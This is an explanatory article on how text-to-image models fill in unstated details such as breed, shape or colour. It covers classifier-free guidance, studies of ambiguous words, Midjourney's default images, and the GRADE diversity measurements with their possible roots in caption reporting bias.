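# How text-to-image models resolve underspecified prompts and default attributes

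## What a prompt leaves open and how an image model fills it in

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train these models on very large collections of images paired with text. The models have become everyday tools, and people make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Most prompts are short. "A dog in a park", for example, doesn't specify the colour of the dog's coat, whether the dog is standing or running, or what the park looks like. These details come from patterns in the training data, settings the developer chose, and chance.

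### What the words fix

The prompt specifies a dog in a park and, on an ordinary reading, only one dog. It leaves open the dog's breed, coat, age and size, whether it wears a collar, what it is doing and which way it faces. The park could be a lawn in Osaka or a gravel square in Madrid, in any season, with or without people. The prompt also doesn't specify whether the picture is a photograph or a woodcut.

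An *attribute* is a visible property such as breed or colour. A system's *default attribute* is the value it produces most often when the prompt doesn't specify one. If most pictures a system generated for "a dog in a park" showed golden retrievers, golden retriever would be its default breed for that prompt.

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, sorted the gaps in prompts by their source. Writers leave out an open-ended set of details that every reader assumes, for example that people in pictures wear clothes, that light has a source and that a carpet has a texture. Other gaps come from loose categories ("a toy" could be any toy) or from words of degree such as "tall", which has no fixed height and means different things in different countries. "A man counting money in a car" leaves open the look of the banknotes and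 the licence plate and the side the steering wheel is on, all of which vary by country. A prompt can also omit an object the scene needs, such as the knife or other tool in "a monkey cutting a cake".

Other gaps exist only because the output is a picture. Every image has a style and a viewpoint, and a photographic one also has an implied lens and exposure time. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that training captions rarely mention which way a subject faces, although subjects in portraits usually face the viewer. A model can therefore learn a visual convention that its training captions rarely describe.

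### Underspecified and ambiguous prompts

"A dog in a park" is an *underspecified* prompt because its meaning is clear but it leaves visible attributes open. "The man picked up the bat" is *ambiguous* because the bat could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Ambiguity can also come from how words combine. In "a cat chasing a mouse on a skateboard", either animal could be on the skateboard, and "three people holding a large book" could involve one book or three.

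Linguists and computer scientists often use "underspecification" for both, and Hutchinson and colleagues follow that usage while listing the two kinds of problem separately. Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, distinguish them more clearly, calling a prompt ambiguous if it has several meanings and underspecified if it lacks the information to describe the image fully. A user who meant a cricket bat and gets the animal has received a wrong picture, but neither a retriever nor a poodle is wrong for a user who asked for a dog. A problem with how a model fills in an underspecified prompt is therefore visible only in the pattern across many images.

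The two can also occur in the same prompt. Once a system has interpreted "bat" as the flying mammal, it still has to fill in a species, a wing position and a time of night.

A picture usually has to show an animal's breed even when the prompt does not mention it. Hahn and colleagues describe the task as a move from low information to high information, which forces the model to make assumptions that nobody stated. Hutchinson and colleagues sketch two partial solutions. In "ambiguity in, ambiguity out", the system keeps the picture as vague as the text by blurring whatever the prompt did not mention, turning a figure away from the viewer, or drawing people as stick figures. In "ambiguity in, diversity out", it returns a set of images that covers the range of readings, so that a request for "a boss" yields many different people. They expect the second to be more workable, but concede that someone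 must still decide which range of possibilities the set should cover.

Without either remedy, a model would probably fall back on correlations in its training data, according to a 2022 position paper. This was an argument rather than a measurement, but the way these models generate images gives good reason to expect it.

### From noise to one picture

Most of the models that researchers have studied closely are diffusion models, a class that includes the Stable Diffusion and FLUX families. To train one, developers take real images, add random noise to them in varying amounts, and have a neural network estimate the noise from the spoiled image and its caption. Generation runs this backwards:

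1. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers that the image network can use.
2. The software draws a field of pure random noise. A number called the *seed* fixes which noise it draws.
3. The network estimates how much of the current field is noise, given the prompt, and the software removes part of it.
4. Step 3 repeats, often a few dozen times, until a clean image remains.

In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 28 denoising steps. Like most current diffusion models, it denoises a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

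Running this procedure with every possible seed would produce a distribution of images for the prompt, written p(image | prompt). A single run gives one sample from it. The same seed with the same prompt, model and settings will ordinarily give the same picture, and a new seed gives a new sample. The model cannot return a dog with the breed left blank, because each step moves the whole field closer to some complete image. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) note in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* that for the prompt "a photo of flowers", the model has to infer a colour, a shape and a background from the random noise, using patterns it learned in training. Yamamoto and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the prompt "capital letter a" produced a dark green letter.

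The seed explains why one picture shows a spaniel and the next a terrier. Spaniels are more common than terriers across a thousand seeds because they are more likely in the distribution users sample from, which differs slightly from the one the model learned.

### Guidance

Sampling straight from the learned distribution works badly. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, report that the images tend to look incoherent and to miss the prompt, even with large models, for reasons that remain unclear. The usual remedy is *guidance*, a sampling setting that pushes the image towards a closer match with the prompt. An early version needed a separate image classifier to do the pushing. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got rid of the classifier. At each step their method runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once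 with an empty one, and combines the two noise estimates:

e = e(no prompt) + w [e(prompt) − e(no prompt)]

The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes to the estimate. With w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with w = 1 the formula reduces to e(prompt). Values above 1 move the estimate further in the prompt's direction than e(prompt). (The w in Ho and Salimans is one less than the w here.) A single network can produce both estimates because training randomly drops the caption from a share of the examples. Ho and Salimans tried dropping 10, 20 and 50 percent of captions; 10 and 20 percent worked about equally well, and 50 percent did worse.

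To see what overshooting does to an unstated attribute, it helps to start from Bayes' rule. The distribution of images given a prompt is proportional to p(image) × p(prompt | image), that is, how common the image is overall times how well the prompt fits it. The network's noise estimates track the slopes of the logarithms of these probabilities, so the bracket in the formula corresponds to the slope of log p(prompt | image). Multiplying a logarithm by w is the same as raising the probability to the power w. In the idealised reading, then, guidance samples from

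p(image) × p(prompt | image)^w

The second factor is implicit in the ratio between the model's distributions with and without the prompt. No part of the system calculates it as a score.

Suppose images show only two kinds of dog, equally common, which match the word "dog" with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. For example, nine in ten photos of the first kind might have the plain word "dog" in their captions, while people who photograph the second kind more often write the name of the breed.

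| w | First kind relative to second | Share of images, first / second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 60% / 40% |
| 3 | 3.4 times | 77% / 23% |
| 5 | 7.6 times | 88% / 12% |
| 7.5 | 21 times | 95% / 5% |

A modest difference in fit now makes nearly all the pictures show the first kind of dog, though neither the model nor how common the dogs are has changed. A set of four pictures will include none of the second kind about 13 percent of the time at w = 1 and about 83 percent of the time at w = 7.5. At the higher setting, returning a small set of images is therefore an unreliable way to cover an open attribute.

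The exponent applies only to the fit. If the second kind of dog is twice as common as the first, it leads at w = 1, with 57 percent of the images. At w = 7.5, the first kind leads again, by more than ten to one. Under this reading, guidance favours whatever the word fits best, so it can overturn a majority in the training data instead of exaggerating it.

### How far real samplers follow the formula

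Guided sampling only roughly reproduces the idealised distribution, because guidance acts at every noise level, and combining two blurred distributions does not give the same result as blurring their combination. Bradley and Nakkiran proved the mismatch with a case simple enough to solve exactly, in which the "images" are single numbers spread in a bell curve of variance 1. With w = 7.5, their formulas give a variance of 0.24 for the idealised distribution, 0.14 for a common sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, and 0.011 for one that adds none. The two samplers are equivalent without guidance, but with it both produce distributions narrower than the ideal, by very different amounts. The figure of 21 in the dog example therefore does not predict how any actual product will behave.

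The direction of the pull can also differ. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, worked out the guided distribution exactly for a model in which the images for a prompt form several clusters, while the no-prompt images form one coarse blob. As w rises, the features that distinguish each cluster grow stronger, and the samples crowd towards the image the sampler would reach from a starting noise of zero. The crowding has a limit, so some variety remains.

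This second effect matters for attributes that have nothing to do with fit. A dog facing left fits the word "dog" as well as one facing right, so under the idealised formula an even split stays even at any w. Pfrommer and colleagues' theory allows the split to become uneven, and on the 2026 model FLUX-Klein-9B they saw near-even splits of this sort lean to one side as guidance rose. Their mathematics rests on assumptions they call unrealistic (all the clusters and the blob must have the same spread), so a good deal of the support for this effect comes from the test on a real model.

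Newer models may have no guidance setting for users to lower. Developers often train a faster network to imitate a guided sampler, and Pfrommer and colleagues observe that this network also reproduces any skew that guidance introduced.

### Generators built on language models

Some image models don't start from noise. The *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the image generator added to ChatGPT that March as autoregressive, unlike the earlier DALL·E 3 series, which used diffusion. An autoregressive model produces an image the way a language model produces text, one small unit, or token, at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far, so chance enters at every token instead of mainly at the start. Once the early tokens have made a long brown ear likely, the later ones have to fit it.

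The two designs can also be combined. A sample picture on OpenAI's launch page shows a whiteboard sketch of a transformer (the network behind language models) processing tokens and passing its result to a diffusion stage that makes the pixels. The newsletter Interconnects AI said the best available guess was that GPT-4o works roughly this way, with diffusion starting from a rough draft instead of random noise. If so, much about the dog would be settled before diffusion began. According to the vendor blog Build Fast with AI, OpenAI declined to say which approach the 2026 successor, gpt-image-2, uses.

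The difference between autoregressive and diffusion models matters less for unstated attributes than it may seem. An autoregressive model also samples from a learned distribution, and it must produce a whole dog, including the attributes the prompt doesn't mention. Pfrommer and colleagues note that guidance is standard in autoregressive models too, so the arithmetic of the toy case isn't specific to diffusion.

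### Four places where the breed can come from

A deployed product usually wraps the image model in other software, and an attribute can be set at any of four stages.

The user can settle the breed first, by writing "a border collie in a park". In the next step, *prompt revision*, a language model rewrites the prompt before the image is made and may add a breed that the user never mentioned. Hahn and colleagues call such expansion a widely known way to improve results. Some products now do more than reword the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can reason and search the web while turning a basic prompt into a finished image. If the breed is still unspecified, the image model's training and guidance determine how likely each breed is, and the seed determines which one appears.

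The finished picture doesn't show which stage supplied the collie. To find out, a tester has to hold some stages fixed and vary another. If the revised prompt already contains the word "collie", the image model was generating what the prompt specified. If it doesn't, and forty-eight of fifty seeds produce collies, the collies probably come from the image model's own tendency to generate that breed. One collie from one seed is very weak evidence of such a tendency.

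## Words with two meanings and words the model does not know

The question of why a model draws a collie when asked for a dog assumes that the model has connected the word "dog" with dogs. That step can fail in two ways. With an ambiguous word such as "bat", the picture may show the wrong meaning or both meanings. A word such as "hevonen", Finnish for horse, may be so rare in the training captions that the model has learned almost nothing about its meaning.

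### Both meanings in one picture

Someone who reads "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium" may imagine an animal or a baseball bat, but not both. Some linguists call this resource sensitivity, meaning that each word has only one role in an interpretation. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, tested whether OpenAI's DALL·E 2 followed the same rule. They wrote 17 prompts containing a word or phrase with two senses and generated 12 images for each. By their prompt-by-prompt counts, 164 of the 204 images (80 percent) showed both senses.

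| Prompt | The two senses | Images with both |
|---|---|---|
| "A fan at a hot sports event" | supporter, cooling device | 12 of 12 |
| "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" | animal, baseball bat | 11 of 12 |
| "A banker collecting dough" | money, bread dough | 9 of 12 |
| "date" | romantic meeting, fruit | 7 of 12 |
| "A person with metal nails" | fingernails, hardware | 6 of 12 |

The 80 percent figure comes from prompts designed to cause the failure. The word "fan" alone usually produced the cooling device. To get both senses, Rassin and colleagues added context that suited the less common sense without ruling out the other, such as a hot sports event, which has supporters and where someone might also want a cooling fan. Of the 17 words, only "bass" and "date" produced both senses without added context. More specific wording mostly fixed the problem. For example, "a fruit bat" over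 a stadium produced only the animal.

A word could also affect a neighbouring object. "A seal is opening a letter" produced a sealed letter in 10 of 12 images, compared with 1 of 12 when "a large water mammal" replaced "a seal". Across ten such pairs, the unwanted property appeared in 92.5 percent of the test images and under 7 percent of the controls. A similar effect occurred even when the ambiguous word, "crane", was not in the prompt. "A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced construction cranes, while "a bird and a construction site" did not. The spelling of "crane" can't explain this result, and Rassin and colleagues take it as a sign that the model converts the prompt into concepts before it draws anything.

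When a prompt contains a word with two meanings, an image model may draw both. The fault could lie in the text encoder, the image generator or both. A common explanation begins with the encoder, which represents such a word as roughly a weighted sum of the numbers for each meaning. Context should shift the weight towards one meaning. When the context supports both, both remain, and nothing in the denoising procedure limits a word to one object. If a prompt includes "bat", "flying" and "baseball", a picture with both an animal and a wooden bat probably fits it better than a picture with only one of them, so guidance would help little and might make the problem worse.

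### What later tests found

DALL·E 2 is now an old system. The largest later count of which meanings appear in images is in *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025). It covers 171 words with more than one meaning, each used as a one-word prompt for 11 open diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. Each model generated 50 images per word, about 94,000 in all, and crowdworkers marked which meanings they saw. Only about 5 percent of the images showed more than one meaning.

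That figure isn't comparable with the 80 percent, because one-word prompts lack the context that caused most of the 2022 failures. The two studies do share one prompt, the bare word "date", which produced both senses in 7 of 12 images from DALL·E 2 and in 6.9 percent of images from the 11 later models. Twelve images is a very small sample, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real difference between the systems. The highest rates of double meanings in the later study were 60 percent for "heel" and 57 percent for "diamond", but some of these images are probably harmless, because an ordinary picture of a foot in a high-heeled shoe, or of a cut gem, can contain both senses.

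Rassin and colleagues suspected that weaker models only looked better on this test because they followed prompts less closely. The 2025 results give this some support, since CogView 4 doubled meanings least often but also often drew none of the listed senses. Kaskov and colleagues found no correlation between a model's size and how often it doubled meanings.

Images that show the wrong meaning of a word may be a bigger practical problem than images that show two meanings at once. Many systems translate prompts into English before generating, which can make a clear word ambiguous. The Russian "свидание" means only a meeting, but its translation, "date", can also produce fruit or a calendar. Kaskov and colleagues tested 37 meanings whose English translation is ambiguous, using the model Playground 2.5, and on average half the images showed a meaning the user had not asked for. When a language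 model expanded the Russian prompt before translation, the share fell to 22 percent. Expanding one-word English prompts did much less to prevent images with two meanings, whose rate fell from 5.5 to 5.0 percent by human count on the one model the researchers tried.

These tests covered only open diffusion models, and Kaskov and colleagues note that autoregressive models may behave differently. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines a related failure in eight systems, including closed products such as OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Nano Banana. Its prompts mention a thing without asking for it to be drawn. One image for "The coach is as fierce as a tiger" showed a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. Depending on the system, 32 to 62 percent of images for such comparisons wrongly included the object. In most of these cases, the object appeared as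 a detail in a scene that still made sense.

The researchers deliberately chose hard prompts, keeping only those on which Google's Gemini had failed at least once in three tries. "Tiger" also has a single meaning here, so this doesn't test double meanings. It resembles the example of the seal and the letter because in both cases a word adds something to the picture that its role in the sentence doesn't justify. Huang and colleagues found a likely reason in the generator's image network, which gave an unwanted object almost as much attention as a requested one, and gave the words that should have suppressed the unwanted object less attention than ordinary words.

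### Sentences with two readings

Ambiguity can also come from a prompt's grammar, even when the meaning of each word is clear. For example, "an elephant and a bird flying" could mean that both animals are in the air or only the bird is. *Is the Elephant Flying?* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2022), named after this example, extends an earlier collection of 237 ambiguous sentences into a benchmark of 1,200 prompts with 4,690 written interpretations. The benchmark covers six main types of ambiguity.

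| Type | Example | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | "The girl approaches the shelf with a green plate" | 74 |
| Verb phrase | "The girl hits the boy holding a birthday cake" | 243 |
| Conjunction | "The girl looks at the red butterfly and bird" | 127 |
| Pronoun | "The girl looks at the bird and the butterfly; it is red" | 21 |
| Ellipsis | "The wolf eats the rabbit. Also the cat." | 45 |
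| Fairness | "An image of a doctor" | 355 |

The other 335 prompts are longer versions, mixtures and miscellaneous cases. The fairness prompts are underspecified rather than ambiguous, since only the person's age, gender and skin colour are left open. The introduction uses words with two senses, such as "cricket", as an example, but the benchmark does not cover them and they remain future work.

The proposed remedy puts a language model between the user and the image model. Given one example of each type, the language model either asks a question ("Is the bird green?") or lists possible scenes for the user to choose from. The system then adds the user's answer to the end of the prompt. In the experiments, a person answered according to an interpretation assigned by the benchmark. DALL·E 2 and an open model, DALL-E Mega, then drew four images for the original prompt and four for the clarified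 one. A program that answers questions about pictures checked whether each image matched the assigned interpretation, and crowdworkers checked 400 of them.

The published version, *Resolving Ambiguities in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), reports that clarification raised the share of matching images by an average of more than 11 percent. Results got worse for prompts with prepositional phrases, which Mehrabi and colleagues attribute to the image models' trouble with prepositions. For some types of ambiguity, such as ellipsis, the models struggled to reach even the rate expected from guessing between the readings. Clarification is therefore of limited use when the image model can't draw the intended scene, such as a wolf and a cat eating a rabbit together.

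The small language models of the time were also unreliable. Given "An image of a biologist", one of them asked whether the animal was a mammal. Both the language models and the image models have since improved. *LaViSA* (2026) is a benchmark that tests how well models use pictures to tell apart the readings of ambiguous sentences. Its researchers had DALL·E 3 illustrate 1,503 sentences with the ambiguity removed, and annotators could generally tell which reading a picture showed. Current image agents can ask clarifying questions about attributes the prompt leaves open, as well as about ambiguous wording.

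### Prompts that give almost no direction

Image models nearly always return a picture, even for a string of letters they cannot interpret. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) studied what the commercial generator Midjourney produces from such prompts. It uses the term "default images" for closely similar pictures produced from unrelated prompts. A default attribute, by contrast, is a single property of something the model has recognised.

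To find prompts that trigger these images, the researchers first tried words with several meanings and oddities such as e-mail addresses, but both produced too few to study. Random characters and emoji worked better, but few people use them when they want a particular picture. The researchers settled on 130 short prompts that someone might plausibly type: unusual names ("Kirk Kirkson"), misspellings ("tractoajrte"), web addresses, Finnish and Tagalog words, abbreviations, and "glitch tokens", strings known to cause strange behaviour in language models. They looked each up in a public index of 5.8 billion captioned images and favoured prompts that were rare or absent. This check was only approximate, because Midjourney's own training data is secret.

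Midjourney 6.1 made four images per prompt, all from the same seed. Two of the researchers sorted the 520 results by eye and found ten recurring pictures. One, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", is a portrait of a woman with a bird where her hat should be. Smaller experiments then changed one thing at a time:

- Other seeds gave other default images, which shared some motifs with the first set.
- Adding a style such as cubism changed the look and kept the motif.
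- In a longer prompt, familiar words took over and the default image disappeared.
- Versions 6.0 and 6.1 gave very similar images, while 5.1 and 5.2 gave more surreal or abstract ones with related motifs.

The idealised formula for guidance may explain this. If a string fits every picture about equally well, only p(image) is left at any w, which is the mix of pictures the model would make with no prompt. "Bat" fits two distinct sets of pictures well, and these compete, which may be why words with several meanings made poor triggers. This explanation is an inference, since Midjourney is closed and a text encoder converts even a nonsense string into numbers. Simonen and colleagues offer a similar explanation, in which known concepts are hills in a landscape and default images come from the plains between them. They add that hidden steps such as prompt rewriting could also play a part.

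The manual study probably overstates how similar default images are in ordinary use, because its images shared a seed. If the text contributes little and the starting noise is identical, the results should look alike. A second analysis avoided this problem by using images that users had made, mostly with random seeds. It covered 757,728 images from 189,432 prompts of at most 25 characters, posted between July 2022 and March 2025. Software grouped images that looked alike, then discarded any group whose prompts shared a common word or were close in meaning.

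The remaining 4,715 groups contained 36,243 images, just under 5 percent of the total. Half the groups had five images or fewer, and the largest had 100. They included portraits, intricate cities and dreamlike scenes, but none of the ten pictures from the manual study. The 5 percent counts candidate default images among short prompts, so little can be inferred from it about Midjourney as a whole. It may also be too high, because fewer than half the prompts were in English and the program that compared meanings was built mainly for English text. It could have treated "dog" and its Italian translation as unrelated. The data also stop before version 7, released in April 2025. Simonen and colleagues expect default images to become rarer as models learn more words, but they didn't test this.

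How much users mind an unknown word in a prompt depends on whether they notice its effect. Simonen and colleagues showed 48 people four images with their prompts and asked them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7. An image that matched its prompt scored 4.6 on average, and a full default image scored 2.4. For the other two, they had secretly replaced part of the prompt with a made-up word before generating the image. Replacing "leaves and flowers" left an obvious gap, and the image scored 2.6. Replacing the raven on a woman's head scored 4.9, slightly above the matching image, because it almost looked as if a raven could be there. The exact scores mean little with one picture per condition, but they show how easily a missing word can go unnoticed. The prompt "modernika" also produced a default image, which a user could reasonably take for a portrait of a fantasy character named Modernika.

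## Why models draw nearly every cookie round

An image model has to fill in what a word leaves open, even when it has learned the word well. Bakers make square and star-shaped cookies, but a prompt that just mentions a cookie usually produces a round one. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) measured such defaults in 12 open models from 2022 to 2024 in *GRADE*, where, in one example, 98 percent of the cookies were round. The researchers suggest that people who caption photographs leave out what is typical, so a model learns the bare word together with the typical look. The evidence for the defaults is much stronger than the evidence for this cause.

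### Counting the cookies

GRADE is an automatic procedure that relies on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles both text and images. For cookies, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes six prompts that mention a cookie without describing it. Three use common settings, such as Christmas festivities, and three use unlikely ones, such as a volcano crater.
2. The image model makes 100 pictures for each prompt.
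3. GPT-4o lists attributes that a viewer could check, such as shape, and the values each could take.
4. GPT-4o looks at every picture and picks a value from the list or "none of the above".
5. The software drops the "none of the above" answers and counts the rest.

The prompts include unlikely settings because common ones can bring their own associations, such as tree-shaped cookies at Christmas. If a model still draws round cookies in a volcano crater, the shape is probably associated with the word "cookie" and not with the scene.

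The full study covered 100 everyday things with about four attributes each, or 405 pairs. Each model made 60,000 images, 720,000 in total.

The results depend on GPT-4o classifying the images correctly, so Rassin and colleagues had three crowdworkers answer the same question about each of 1,000 images. GPT-4o's answers matched the majority's 90.2 percent of the time. In a second check, on cake shapes in 1,800 images, they matched 92.8 percent of the time. About one in nine images in the first check got "none of the above", usually because the image model had failed to draw the object.

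### Turning the counts into a score

*Default-mode diversity* is how evenly a model spreads its images over the values a prompt leaves open. GRADE measures it with *normalised entropy*. If p is the share of images with a given value, and the list has k values, then

score = −Σ p log₂ p ÷ log₂ k

The sum is the entropy, a measure of how hard it is to predict the next image. Dividing it by log₂ k, the highest entropy possible with k values, gives a score between 0 and 1.

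Suppose the list has four shapes, and 98 of 100 cookies are round and two are square. The entropy is 0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.64, or about 0.14. The maximum for four shapes is 2, so the score is about 0.07. Other splits over the same four shapes give:

| Share of each shape | Score |
|---|---|
| 98%, 2%, 0%, 0% | 0.07 |
| 80%, 20%, 0%, 0% | 0.36 |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.68 |
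| 25% each | 1.00 |

A model can therefore score near 0.7 even when it produces one option far more often than any other. The scale also treats an even split between options as ideal, which is debatable when most real cookies are round.

The score also depends on how many options are on the list. GPT-4o listed 16 possible materials for a bin, so a model that made half its bins plastic and half metal would score only 0.25, while an even split on a yes-or-no attribute scores 1. The list for a bin's shape also includes both "circular" and "round", although the researchers checked for synonyms. These flaws affect the level of the scores more than the ranking of models, because every model is scored against the same lists.

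*GeoDiv* (2026), a framework for measuring geographical diversity, converts entropy into an "effective number" of answers, which is easier to picture. The effective number of shapes is 1.1 for the 98 round cookies and two square ones, compared with 4 for four equally common shapes.

A measure of how different the pictures look overall can rate a hundred round cookies on a hundred different tables as varied, while a measure of shape would show that the cookies are all round. *ACVA-Bench* (2026), which tests how models depict abstract concepts, uses the term "pseudo-diversity" for a similar pattern, in which images differ on the surface but repeat the same visual metaphor. To detect this, a vision-language model describes the metaphor in each image, and software checks whether the descriptions are alike even though the images differ.

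But entropy doesn't show which value is most common. A model that drew 98 percent of its cookies square would also score 0.07. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *DefaultShift* when they compared slow image models with faster replacements. They used total variation distance, the share of images that would have to change value for two distributions to match. In 67 of 1,152 comparisons, the entropy score changed by 0.05 or less while the distance between the colour distributions was at least 0.30. Some of that distance is sampling noise, but a change from mostly grey cars to mostly red ones could leave the entropy score the same.

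### What the 12 models drew

Rassin and colleagues say a model has a *default behaviour* when it gives a thing the same attribute value in at least 80 percent of its images. The table pools the images from all six prompts and shows each model's average score and the share of the 405 pairs that met this threshold.

| Model | Average score | Pairs with a default behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.64 | 39% |
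| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.64 | 40% |
| DeepFloyd-M | 0.64 | 39% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.63 | 40% |
| DeepFloyd-L | 0.62 | 39% |
| DeepFloyd-XL | 0.61 | 40% |
| SDXL | 0.59 | 44% |
| SDXL-LCM | 0.58 | 44% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.52 | 50% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.48 | 55% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.47 | 56% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.47 | 56% |

Pooling makes the models look more varied than they would to someone using a single prompt. When each prompt was scored separately, the scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.54, and 49 to 70 percent of cases met the threshold.

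Many of the defaults are unremarkable. FLUX.1-schnell made every clock analogue, and Stable Diffusion 1.1 showed bricks stacked with other bricks 97 percent of the time. Other defaults deserve more attention, such as SDXL making 99.6 percent of its detectives male. The threshold is easier to reach when an attribute has only two values. A yes-or-no attribute with an 80/20 split counts as a default behaviour despite scoring 0.72, which is higher than any model's average.

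The averages combine very different scores for individual attributes. For FLUX.1-dev, the colour of cars in a dealership scored 0.78, while rugs in a palace scored 0 because every one had a pattern. For most models, the scores cluster near the two ends of the scale.

Larger models tended to score lower. The correlation between model size and score was −0.70, or −0.84 using rank order alone. The researchers make no causal claim, because 12 models is a small sample and the models also differ in training data and design. The models also come from just three families, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent data points. Each ran at its default settings, so guidance strength may have differed between them.

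Models that failed more often to draw the requested object also scored higher for variety, with a correlation of 0.80. Rassin and colleagues suggest that better prompt-following may reduce variety. Labelling errors could explain some of the difference, since wrong answers are spread across the list of possible answers and raise the score. GPT-4o's labels for cake shape matched people's for 99.5 percent of SDXL-Turbo's images but only 88 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.4's.

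*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found the opposite trend using human raters. Raters saw two sets of eight images and chose the one that varied more in a named attribute, such as the colour of apples. Across 86 object-attribute pairs, no model significantly beat the newer Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1, while the older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 beat no other model. Before choosing, raters counted the different values in each set. By that count, seven red apples and one green one are as diverse as four of each, whereas entropy is clearly higher for the even split. The studies also have no models in common, so they don't settle whether newer models are less varied.

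In a pilot with sets of four images, raters gave the expected answer 82.5 percent of the time when they were told which attribute to judge and 30 percent when they weren't.

### What captions leave out

Someone who posts a photo of a banana rarely writes "yellow banana", because readers will assume the colour. They are more likely to mention the colour if the banana is green. This tendency to omit the obvious, called *reporting bias*, also appears in the captions that image models learn from. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) searched 2.33 billion English captions from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, for colour words directly before nouns. The most common colour was green before "banana" and black before "swan" and "cherry".

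The pattern has many exceptions. In two lists of nouns with a typical colour, captions used that colour word more often than any other for 55 percent of the first list and 71 percent of the second. "Black swan" and "black cherry" are also set phrases, so they are weak evidence of what people leave out.

Because of reporting bias, text often leaves out the usual colour of things. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that this limits what language models trained only on text learn about colour, and that training on images as well reduces the problem. An image model's training pictures show yellow bananas whether or not the captions mention the colour, so the model can learn to associate the word "banana" alone with yellow.

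An invented example shows how captions could make the default stronger than the photographs alone would. Suppose there are 100 banana photos:

| | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|
| All photos | 80 | 20 |
| Caption names the colour | 4 | 15 |
| Caption just says "banana" | 76 | 5 |

"Green banana" is now more common than "yellow banana", as it is in LAION. But 94 percent of the photos captioned just "banana" are yellow, compared with 80 percent of all the photos. A model that learned this perfectly would draw 94 percent of its bananas yellow when prompted with "banana", so it would seem to exaggerate its training data if compared with all 100 photos. The same problem arises in studies of gender bias. Guidance could narrow the output further, because 95 percent of the yellow photos are captioned just "banana", compared with only 25 percent of the green ones.

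If this is the cause, different captions should help. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, found that the instructions human captioners receive affect which kinds of information they leave out.

### Testing the explanation

Rassin and colleagues tested their explanation on Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.4 and 2.1, all trained on LAION. They chose 50 pairs of a thing and an attribute. For each thing, they collected up to 150 LAION captions that mentioned it without stating or implying the attribute. For example, they excluded "A classic chocolate chip cookie" because it implies a round shape. GPT-4o filtered the captions, and crowdworkers approved 95 percent of those it accepted.

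They then applied GRADE to the original photographs and to 20 generated images per caption. They also compared the photographs with the images from the main study, for which GPT-4o had written the prompts. The table shows how closely the generated images matched the photographs. A correlation of 1 or a distance of 0 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Prompts | Model's score | LAION's score | Correlation | Distance |
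|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION captions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | new | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | LAION captions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | new | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION captions | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | new | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

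The three models reproduce much of the mix of attributes found in photographs with bare captions. The match is weaker for the new prompts, but half of those prompts used unlikely settings, so some loss is unsurprising.

This is good evidence that the models learned their defaults from the training data, but much weaker evidence that the captions caused those defaults. The study didn't measure how common each attribute is across all the LAION photographs of an object, whatever their captions said. It therefore can't separate the effect of what captioners omit from the simpler possibility that nearly all photographed cookies are round. In that case, a model would probably draw round cookies however people captioned them.

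The test also leaves out the models with the strongest defaults. LAION's photographs scored 0.64 or 0.65, about the same as the three models in the test. FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.47 in the main study, and their developers haven't released the training data. Bare captions may help explain why no model comes close to 1, but the LAION comparison can't explain why these two models scored 0.47 rather than 0.64.

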